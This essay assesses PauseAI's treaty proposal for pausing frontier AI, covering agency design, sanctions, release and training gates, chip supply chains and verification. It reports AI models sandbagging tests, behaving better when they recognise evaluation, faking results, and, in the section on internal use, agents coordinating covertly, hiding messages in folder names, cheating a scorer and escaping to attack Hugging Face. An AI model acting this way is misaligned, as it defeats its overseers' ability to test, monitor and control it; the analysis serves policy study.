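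Even the IAEA's inspections depend on consent. Countries without nuclear weapons accept them when they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their own sites to open. An AI agency on the same pattern would let the two countries that train most of the frontier models choose which sites it could inspect. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

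Counting chips also differs from counting uranium. *AI breakout time* notes that a bomb and a frontier model each need one very specific material, enriched uranium and advanced chips respectively. The IAEA can plan around a fixed amount, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so the agency would have to keep revising its equivalent figure. In an emergency, MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change key thresholds for up to 30 days before the governing council has to approve the change.

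PauseAI's agency has more in common with the plan that Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented to the UN in 1946. He proposed an authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work and license and inspect the rest. He also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a scheme to preserve the American nuclear monopoly and rejected it, then tested its own bomb in 1949. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, was the weaker body that both sides could accept. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has revived the name, and its president, Guerreschi, counts PauseAI among its member organisations.

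PauseAI rejects the part of Baruch's plan in which the authority does the dangerous work itself. In the undated copy of its objections page, PauseAI writes that MAGIC, a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI, "is not a PauseAI proposal". The December 2025 copy omits the name and is a little more open to a joint project. In it, PauseAI writes that countries should discuss whether to have one, like the particle physics laboratory CERN, once a pause is in place and they are no longer racing.

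At least one international body, the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, issues licences. It has approved around 30 contracts to explore for minerals on the deep ocean floor. It can do this because that part of the seabed belongs to no country, whereas every data centre stands on some country's territory. Even there, its power is limited. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in the same waters.

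An agency could still have real licensing power if each member country made it a crime to train a large model without the agency's approval. National police and courts would then enforce the agency's decisions, and it would need only enough staff to make them well. PauseAI doesn't describe such a law, but without one the agency could only recommend against a training run.

PauseAI only briefly mentions the agency's periodic meetings on safety research, but they could be important, since someone has to notice when training could safely resume. The Montreal Protocol has a good model for this. At least every four years, panels of scientists and engineers report on the ozone layer and the available substitutes, and the members use these reports to decide whether to change the limits. PauseAI doesn't specify who would attend the agency's meetings, when they would take place or how they would affect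 the rules.

### Three other designs

Miotti and Wasil published a draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in November 2023, drawing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Existential Risk Observatory announced its design in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. The design built on "if-then commitments", an idea from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Companies or governments make these commitments in advance and carry them out if a model shows certain dangerous abilities. MIRI published the most detailed of the three proposals in November 2025.

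| Design | When training has to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of compute; a "Danger Threshold" triggers regulation | Member states, which would negotiate an enforcement agency later |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Existential Risk Observatory (2024) | When auditors judge the risks unacceptable | A network of national AI safety institutes |
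| MIRI (2025) | Above 10^24 FLOP, with prior approval needed from 10^22; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents move to monitored sites | A council of the United States and China, acting unanimously |

Suppose a company in Texas wants to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion parameters and expects it to score 80% on MMLU. Under PauseAI's rules, the company wouldn't have to guarantee the model's safety, but it would need the agency's approval because the model has more than a billion parameters. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, it could probably go ahead, since a run this small is unlikely to be above the threshold for audits. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, whether it could go ahead would depend on the thresholds countries agreed on.

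MIRI's rules would be much more intrusive. The company would have to give the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could examine the model at intervals and pause training. To protect trade secrets, staff would review the data in person at the secure site. Even so, American and Chinese companies probably wouldn't welcome each other's officials into their data centres. But the two governments might find a deal easier because they would rely on their own inspectors instead of trusting an agency.

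MIRI's council also solves the problem of consent by giving the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, a veto over everything. This contradicts PauseAI's rule against vetoes, and presumably means that the council couldn't find either country guilty of a violation without that country's agreement. Each country's ability to leave and start racing again would hold the treaty together between the two. MIRI requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the others may act to ensure that the departing country can't build a superintelligence. PauseAI's proposal has no rule about withdrawal.

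The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require less, so it might be easier to agree on. It would cover both military and civilian models, and would require tests of the models and audits of developers' security and management. Its weakness is that the institutes are part of governments. If the American institute judged an American model too dangerous, it would have to say so against the wishes of American industry.

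Some of the tools MIRI borrows have a poor record. Its "challenge inspections", which one member can demand at short notice at another's site, come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member of that convention has requested one in almost three decades, perhaps because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing and invites retaliation.

### Sanctions and force

PauseAI says little about penalties. Neither dated version of the proposal mentions them, nor do the five passages quoted from the April 2026 proposal. PauseAI does discuss them on its objections page, where it writes that countries that don't comply "should be punished" and that economic sanctions may be sufficient, "but military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". The wording is the same in the undated copy of that page and the one from December 2025.

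The phrase "don't comply with the treaty" doesn't cover countries that never joined, which are the most likely offenders, because they have no treaty obligations to break. Other countries may still refuse to trade with them, so sanctions could be used against members and non-members alike. The UN Charter, however, allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a treaty among some countries can't remove that protection from the rest. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is also void if a country signed it because of an unlawful threat of force, so members couldn't legally threaten to bomb a country to make it join.

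Other supporters of a ban have addressed enforcement in more detail. MIRI proposes that, except in emergencies, countries use trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council before launching cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. An attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the damage to others and stop once the dangerous activity stopped. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that countries should make it very clear in advance that they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates and force is never needed.

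The nearest real example, the US bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, is discouraging. The attack did a lot of damage, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly end the access inspectors need to know what is left.

Force also would not work against the countries most able to break the treaty, the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. Only weaker countries would have to take the threat seriously, and that would probably not help PauseAI win "buy-in from all countries".

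Sanctions against the two leaders, the United States and China, are more plausible but still difficult. If China broke the treaty, the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could cut off chips and the machines that make them. But they already restrict much of this trade, so they would have less left to threaten. If the United States broke it, the Dutch and Taiwanese would have to act against the country they rely on for defence. China also has leverage, as it showed in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs. However, a government that believed it was a few months from superintelligence might accept any loss of trade.

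### Is there a plan yet?

During the 2023 debate about a pause, critics complained that nobody had offered a concrete plan with clear criteria, support from the countries that mattered and a way to monitor them. This criticism largely applied to PauseAI's first demands, which set no thresholds.

Researchers have since worked extensively on criteria and monitoring. Miotti and Wasil's draft appeared within months, though it left the enforcement agency to later negotiations. MIRI's draft sets numbers, deadlines and procedures, including the five days a country has to answer an inquiry. Al Ramiah and colleagues organise their Compute Pause Button around making rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. *Is a pause enforceable* compares eight existing schemes for stopping AI development or verifying a treaty. PauseAI's proposal is much less detailed than any of these, but a campaign group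 doesn't need to draft every article itself.

The treaty still lacks political support. Scher, Abecassis and Peter Barnett (2026) believe that the agreement they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the academic version of MIRI's draft, would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today. They also write that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist yet, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament, a member of the Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support.

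## Rules for releasing and using models

PauseAI wants powerful models to need approval both before training and before public release. To start a training run, a developer would need the agency's approval and, for the largest models, a guarantee of safety. The agency would then decide on release after the model is tested. In both dated versions of the proposal, PauseAI would "only allow deployment of models after no dangerous capabilities are present".

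A model with a correct safety guarantee should pass the release gate easily. The gate matters more for other models. It applies to models of any size, including those too small to need a guarantee, and it gives the agency a chance to catch a model whose guarantee was wrong.

### What a model must not be able to do

The rule applies to what a model can do, so a chatbot that knows how to make a nerve agent would fail even if it refuses to explain it. This is stricter than what companies do now. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with extra safeguards. Under PauseAI's rule, that doubt would probably have prevented the release.

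Independent experts would follow common standards and look for dangerous abilities by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Today the developer often decides who can test a model. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Google DeepMind didn't give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. It did give the institute pre-release access to Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after PauseAI UK published an open letter criticising the company. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* says some companies do no safety testing at all. PauseAI hopes a treaty will be easier to reach if governments adopt the same tests and limits.

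PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change as AI improves, but neither dated version of the proposal contains a list. The evaluations page says no model should be able to copy itself to other machines or build more powerful AI. PauseAI's objections page mentions writing code, which nearly every chatbot can do. PauseAI presumably means something far beyond ordinary programming, but the agency would have to decide how far.

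An agency would need to settle in advance which test results count as a dangerous capability, and RepliBench shows why this is hard. The AI Security Institute published the test in 2025 to measure self-replication through 20 kinds of task, such as renting a server or copying a model's parameters out of a poorly protected system. On 15 of the 20, the best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The institute still judged that none of the models was a credible threat, because they struggled with steps such as identity checks.

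### Why PauseAI doesn't rely on tests

Both dated versions of the proposal warn that "fully relying on model evaluations is not enough". One reason is that a test before release comes too late to prevent some accidents. PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* points out that regulating only the release of models still lets companies create dangerous ones, which could leak or escape.

The tests can also be wrong. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety arguments based on tests often depend on the assumptions that a model can't do harm with an ability it hasn't shown, and that testers will see weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the full one appears.

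The first assumption fails if testers don't bring out a model's full abilities. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic fail to do this and usually don't explain why strong results on biology and hacking tests should be reassuring.

Testing also fails if a model deliberately does badly. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet some multiplication problems. Nobody told the model to underperform, but its accuracy fell from 99% when it had a reason to do well to 34% when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic.

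A model could do this selectively if it could tell a test from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing tests, the model behaved worse in some scenarios.

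Training a model against bad behaviour can make its test results harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop covertly breaking rules, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

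Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in four tests out of five, and behaves safely in those. If it does something dangerous once in every 1,000 real tasks, testers will see this only once in every 5,000 tests. After 3,000 tests with no dangerous behaviour, testers would normally be 95% confident that the rate in real tasks was below one in 1,000. For this model, they could be 95% confident only that it was below five in 1,000.

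Evidence from 2026 suggests that agencies should also check whether the results are genuine. In May, METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do on their own, published a report on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of them, the agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

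The second assumption, that warning signs come early, depends on testers knowing what to look for. *Declare and Justify* (2024) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling the prediction of a model's capabilities before training "a fun guessing game". Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, has worried that testing isn't mature enough for what governments and companies are relying on it to do.

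Tests are still useful because they are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a model copies itself to another machine during a test, that shows it can. PauseAI's release rule requires showing that a model lacks the ability, which is harder, and this is a good reason to have a training gate as well.

On its evaluations page, PauseAI instead says governments should press the "Pause Button" when tests show that models are entering "the danger zone", much as under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, training could then continue everywhere, whereas under the proposal one dangerous model might be released.

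### A veto over safe systems

A superhuman system could meet the safety condition and still harm other countries, for instance by following a government's instruction to win every trade negotiation. The coalition veto that PauseAI added in 2026 would apply to such cases, because it covers a system's instructions and values as well as its release.

*One year of PauseAI UK* gives two reasons for the veto. Countries that expect to miss out on the benefits of AI could use the veto to demand a fair share, and democracies could use it to stop an authoritarian government from oppressing its people with AI. Being able to demand a share would also give countries with no AI industry an incentive to join, which the rest of the treaty does not.

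The effect of a veto depends on how large a coalition must be to block a release. The Council of the European Union, where member governments vote on laws, normally lets four countries block a law if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. Under a similar rule for the whole world, India and China, which together have about 35% of the world's people, would need only a couple of allies. The United States, with about 4%, would need many. PauseAI UK wants democracies to use the veto against oppression, but counting countries equally would help authoritarian states as well as small ones. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes about 60 of 195 countries as "not free". If a third of all countries could block a release, these governments would almost have enough votes to stop a system that gave their citizens uncensored information.

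The veto could also block a system that most people would welcome. If a company had a superhuman AI that could design new medicines, a coalition might withhold approval to get cheaper access while patients waited. PauseAI UK wants poorer countries to have this bargaining power, but it would be hard to allow fair demands without also allowing extortion.

Checking instructions would take continuous work, because a developer can change them in minutes. In May 2025 someone at xAI altered the instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Values are harder to check than instructions, since they come from training and nobody can reliably read them from a model's parameters. The word "superhuman" would also cause disputes. It could cover chess programs, which have been better than any person for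 decades, and a developer facing a veto would have a strong incentive to argue that its new system was not superhuman.

PauseAI UK also expects the international agency to control any superhuman AI before its release and to use that AI to enforce the treaty. Holding such systems would make the agency the kind of single point of failure that PauseAI wants to avoid, even if it hadn't built them. Using one to search for illegal data centres would also look very much like a deployment, so a coalition that included the suspected violators might be able to veto the search.

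Kenya could join a blocking coalition under PauseAI's plan but would have no say on the two-country council in MIRI's draft treaty. The United States and China would probably prefer MIRI's arrangement.

### Models that are already out

Both gates work best on models that don't exist yet. PauseAI expects almost all existing AI to stay legal, but the release rule has no exception for it. The rule could be read to cover existing chatbots, since a company arguably deploys its chatbot again each time a customer opens the app. If the agency read it that way, it would have to test every popular chatbot in the treaty's first months. If it exempted existing products, a new company's model could fail a test that an equally capable older model never had to take, which would protect established companies from some competition.

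The list of dangerous capabilities can change after a model is released. If the agency added political persuasion to the list in 2028, a company could withdraw its chatbot in an afternoon, but neither dated version of the proposal gives the agency the power to order this. Approval to release a model should probably expire, like a driving licence, so that the agency can test the model again.

A second test wouldn't help much for open-weight models, because the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, and no one can recall the copies. PauseAI would forbid developers to open-source models with dangerous capabilities. However, CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that further training could give a model new dangerous capabilities after it has passed its safety tests. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from a version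 of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

The agency should therefore test what a skilled person could turn an open-weight model into. OpenAI did something like this before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as good at biology and hacking as they could make it, and concluded that even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Such a test can only use the methods available at the time, and people will still have the model when better methods arrive. A sensible release rule would demand a larger margin of safety for open weights than for a model on the developer's own servers, but PauseAI's rule applies the same standard to both.

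Tools can get around both gates without further training. Suppose a developer releases a model with 20 billion parameters that answers questions well but can't do much else. A year later, someone publishes a program that lets the model run code, keep notes and divide a job among 500 copies of itself. The combination might be able to break into company networks, but neither gate applies because nobody has trained or released a new model. AutoGPT, an early program of this kind, came out in 2023. PauseAI's guide to regulation gives a ban on such programs as an example of a rule on users, but PauseAI thinks rules on users offer very little protection because they depend on millions of people obeying them. The proposal doesn't include the ban, although it considers limits on publishing software that makes existing models more capable.

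Red teams can reduce the problem by working in large groups and testing models with the best tools available, but they can't test models with tools that don't exist yet.

### Before any release

PauseAI's guide describes deployment as the stage at which a developer shares a trained model with the public. Under that definition, a company could use a model internally for years without the release rules applying. The most serious AI incident of 2026 happened during internal use of an unreleased model.

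In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack* reports that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that the model behind the incident was not intended for public release.

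The agents communicated by leaving files for each other in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. They also used a flaw in it to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. The agents originally aimed to cheat on the test. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to get the answers or fool the automatic scorer.

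The release gate could not have prevented the agents from breaking out, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. It was testing them for dangerous capabilities, which the gate requires. Testers need to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so requiring more tests also creates more chances for this kind of accident.

The training gate would very probably have stopped OpenAI from training the model. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but a model this capable would almost certainly meet at least one of PauseAI's three tests, and OpenAI couldn't have guaranteed its safety. If the treaty had taken effect after OpenAI finished training the model, though, the company could have run ExploitGym without breaking either rule.

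PauseAI's demand for oversight during training might have helped even without a ban. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other, and by the end of the month they had found a way onto the internet. OpenAI admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it broke down, and the company investigated and locked the service down without grasping the full extent of what was happening. After OpenAI rebuilt it, the agents hid their messages in folder names. To catch this sooner, an inspector from the agency would have needed access to the same records as OpenAI's staff and more suspicion than they had.

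The investigation afterwards shows how hard that job would be. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigators to the week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days. The investigators used AI models to help with the analysis, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called those models "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. An international agency would need the right to see everything, and it couldn't leave the analysis to AI.

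PauseAI could close much of the gap by requiring the agency's approval before a developer first uses a model internally. The agency couldn't base that decision on full tests of the model, because running them would already be internal use. It would have to check the test environment instead, and let the developer start with a few closely watched agents before running a thousand. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the EU's AI Act, said at PauseAI's conference in February 2026 that the Act's code of practice could be extended to cover use inside AI companies. PauseAI UK hopes to work with him on this, but PauseAI's proposal still mentions only "deployment".

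## Controls on chips, algorithms and hidden training

A limit on training only works if inspectors can find the people who break it, and PauseAI mainly wants to find them through their chips. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips that cost $10,000 each, or $250 million for the chips alone. Chips in that quantity are harder to hide than an algorithm, which anyone can email, because they need a large building, a lot of electricity and one of very few suppliers.

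### From design to data centre

Nvidia and most of its rivals design chips but have other companies make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which PauseAI says makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips. TSMC projects patterns of light onto silicon discs (wafers) coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japanese companies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that use it, at about $200 million each. The German company Zeiss supplies their mirrors, and PauseAI thinks it is probably the only company that can.

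The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate this market.

PauseAI calls each of these steps a choke point, where one company or government could stop all the later ones. That seems right for ASML and Zeiss and nearly right for TSMC, but Nvidia is much easier to replace. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

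China is the main reason to doubt that the choke points will last. PauseAI's volunteers, working on their account of the supply chain in 2025, described the Chinese toolmaker SMEE as generations behind ASML. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had taken in teams from SMEE and begun mass production of a better machine. The machine uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology that prints coarser patterns than EUV, with a layer of water to make the patterns finer. A factory can get closer to EUV's precision by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but each exposure adds cost and can introduce errors. SMIC, China's leading chip factory, already does this with imported machines, and many of its advanced chips are faulty.

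China makes few DUV lithography machines so far. Aishengna reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, sees the possible start of a second supply chain, though one that still depends on foreign parts. China's EUV efforts are further behind. James describes a prototype that has made no chips, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that one startup needs another three to five years to commercialise its light source, which is one part of a machine.

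Memory is probably the tighter constraint for now. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet. Huawei still sells AI chips with what it calls its own HBM and hasn't said who makes it. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Chinese companies have bought HBM from the three foreign makers on the grey market since the United States tightened its export controls in December 2024. A treaty inspector would have to find out where Huawei's memory comes from, which nobody outside the company seems to know yet.

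Even so, Chinese chips are arriving in large numbers. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If each does half the work of an H100, the site could reach 10^25 FLOP in about four days. However, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones mostly for running finished models. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, reports that another Chinese company, MetaX, says it is mass-producing an AI chip with an entirely domestic supply chain, though MetaX has obvious reasons to exaggerate.

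On its objections page, PauseAI writes that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan have enough control over the supply chain to keep chips from uncooperative states. This is still roughly true of the best chips, but much less true of chips good enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run. China would be the hardest country to make cooperate.

### Stopping supply without a treaty

Besides a treaty, PauseAI would seek a pause by lobbying Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, or the governments with leverage over them, until one of the three stops supplying the AI industry. The effects would be quite different depending on which company stopped, though PauseAI expects the same result from each.

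If Nvidia stopped, TSMC could sell the spare capacity to Google, AMD and others, and the industry would recover within a year or two. If TSMC stopped, most of the supply of the best new chips would end within months, because Samsung and Intel couldn't replace it quickly. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep running for years, as long as ASML kept servicing their machines. ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely, a precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and PauseAI concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built".

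But that button would only stop factories from making new chips, and data centres already hold millions of advanced ones. A company with a million H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in eight hours, or 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times PauseAI's limit, in eleven months. Stopping supply would therefore slow the growth of training runs and, over several years, shrink the total stock of chips as they wore out, but it wouldn't pause training in the sense PauseAI means.

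The companies' leaders would also have to give up most of their revenue. A forum post, *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, discusses a 95% fall in production for a few years and supposes that these leaders would have to be "miraculously" convinced. Governments are more likely to act, and the Dutch government has already done so on a smaller scale by never letting ASML sell EUV machines to China. This has kept Chinese factories years behind, but it has also given China a strong reason to build its own machines.

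Japan tried something similar in 2019, when it restricted exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. South Korean companies found other suppliers, their factories kept running, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

If the Netherlands stopped ASML's sales to everyone, the United States would be angry and could retaliate by withholding the American parts that go into ASML's machines. China would lose the least, because it already can't buy the best machines and has begun to make its own. So a supply stop outside a treaty would mostly hold back the countries that are ahead, and China would gain on them. PauseAI wants a treaty partly to avoid this outcome, but its theory of change doesn't discuss how a supply stop could cause it.

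### Looking for a secret run

If countries signed a treaty, someone would have to check that they were complying. PauseAI takes its methods from a 2024 paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, which lists ten. The proposal leaves out satellite images and replaces customs data with "tracking GPUs". The ten methods could reveal where the chips went, where the data centre is, and what is happening inside it.

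| What inspectors look for | Methods | Ways around them |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | Customs data; financial records; inspections of chip factories; tracking of chip locations | Make chips at home; buy through many small companies; refuse entry; disable the tracking or fake a location |
| The data centre | Satellite and infrared images; electricity use; inspections of data centres | Build underground; share a site with another heavy user of power; refuse entry |
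| The training run | Whistleblowers; inspections of AI developers; chips that report excessive use | Tell few people and threaten them; keep incriminating code elsewhere; alter the chips' software |

A government that has signed the treaty and wants to secretly train a model with 10^25 FLOP would need 10,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, for about 33 days.

At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. Banks and customs officers should notice one laboratory ordering them all, so a government training in secret would probably use a dozen front companies in several countries. A country with its own chip factory could avoid customs altogether. A wafer holds about 60 H100-sized processors, and if half of them work, 10,000 chips take about 330 wafers. A factory that handles 20,000 wafers a month can process that many in half a day. Occasional visits would miss so short a run, so inspectors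 would need a complete count of wafers going in and chips coming out.

Next, the government has to hide the data center. With cooling, 10,000 H100s use about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes use. A new building in a field with its own substation and rows of cooling units would be easy to spot in satellite images. An old aluminium smelter would be a better hiding place, because smelters use hundreds of megawatts and already give off a lot of heat.

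Electricity records might still reveal a hidden training run. During training, thousands of chips calculate and pause in step, so their total power use rises and falls. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. But engineers can smooth out the swings with batteries, or by running pointless calculations on the chips during the pauses.

Keeping staff quiet is harder than hiding a project's power use. If 100 engineers, electricians and guards know about a secret training project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. In a country where informers' families go to prison, each person's chance of reporting might be 0.1%, which lowers the chance of at least one report to about 10%. Whistleblowers are therefore least useful in repressive countries, where monitoring is most needed.

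If the chips have a tracking system, the government could disconnect them from it. Inspectors would see that 10,000 chips had stopped reporting, but chips also stop reporting when they break. If 3% of a million chips fail each year, 30,000 stop reporting for that reason alone. The treaty would need to require owners to hand over broken chips, or at least prove that they destroyed them.

The ten detection methods tend to fail together, so adding up their chances of success overstates how likely someone is to notice. A government that makes its own chips, puts them in a military factory and frightens the staff has weakened most of the methods at once. Inspectors also have little time, because a trillion-parameter model fits on a single large hard drive. If they arrive on day 40, they may find the chips but not the model.

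The methods work much better against larger projects. Scher and colleagues are confident in verification because frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A run fifty times larger, like the one Epoch estimates for Grok 4, would need 500,000 H100s for the same 33 days, too many for a smelter to hide. *Is a pause enforceable* asks where the "breakdown point" lies, the size below which runs are too small for any government to police.

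### Chips that need a licence

Inspectors would have an easier job if chips stopped working without permission. PauseAI wants governments to require this, through a change to the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls a device. It would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip firmware with a counter and the licensing authority's public key, a long number that anyone may know.
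2. The counter falls as the chip does calculations. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.
3. The owner asks the authority for more, giving the chip's serial number and explaining what it is for.
4. If the authority agrees, it writes a short message that names the chip and the extra amount of work. It signs the message with its private key, a second number that it keeps secret.
5. The owner loads the message onto the chip. The firmware uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has used this licence before, and then it raises the counter.

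The owner can bring the message to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip never has to go online. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore call the method offline licensing. Nobody can forge a licence without the private key, and a licence for one chip is useless on another. If each licence covered a week of work, a company that lost the authority's trust could do at most 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of PauseAI's limit, on 10,000 H100s before the chips stopped. The authority could pause all the chips by no longer signing licences.

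That would also stop the chips that run hospital software and ordinary chatbots, because a counter measures only how much a chip computes. To find out what the chip was being used for, the authority would have to rely on the owner's explanation or send an inspector. Al Ramiah and colleagues list another mechanism that might help, a "fixed set", which limits which other chips a chip can connect to. A group of 64 chips can run a large model for customers, but it would take 14 years to do 10^25 FLOP. Limiting chips to groups of that size would separate training from use fairly well until someone found a good way to train across many small groups with slow connections between them.

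Companies already use parts of this system. Since 2023 Intel has sold some server processors with features that stay off until the customer buys a signed licence. Nvidia's H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so an owner can't simply replace it with a version without the counter. PauseAI says chips could have licensing firmware "within a year".

The chip industry's closest precedent is less encouraging. In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which a new gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying up its cards. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 independent programmers had defeated it completely. They only wanted to earn a little more from mining, whereas a government trying to build a superintelligence would spend far more and could open the chips to attack the hardware.

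Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that change the hardware, were not ready for use. PauseAI also mentions flexHEGs, chips that could destroy themselves if someone broke the rules, but says they are at the research stage and could take a long time. For chips that already exist, PauseAI suggests that governments list every company that has AI chips, call them, and later get them to update the firmware. Honest companies would do it, but a company planning a secret training run would make excuses not to.

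Location checks are closer to routine use. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its internal key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 200 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip look farther away, but making it look nearer requires stealing the key. PauseAI says the method can be accurate to within tens of kilometres. That is enough to show that a chip has left the country, but the method doesn't show what the chip is doing.

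American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that can locate its chips, but customers can choose whether to install it, so smugglers presumably wouldn't use it.

Political objections may delay these systems longer than engineering problems. Whoever held the private key could switch off another country's AI industry. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any and argued that a kill switch would help hackers. Requiring both the United States and China to sign every licence would prevent either from allowing training alone, but it would also let each shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Both governments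 would probably prefer inspectors to a licensing system.

### When training gets cheap

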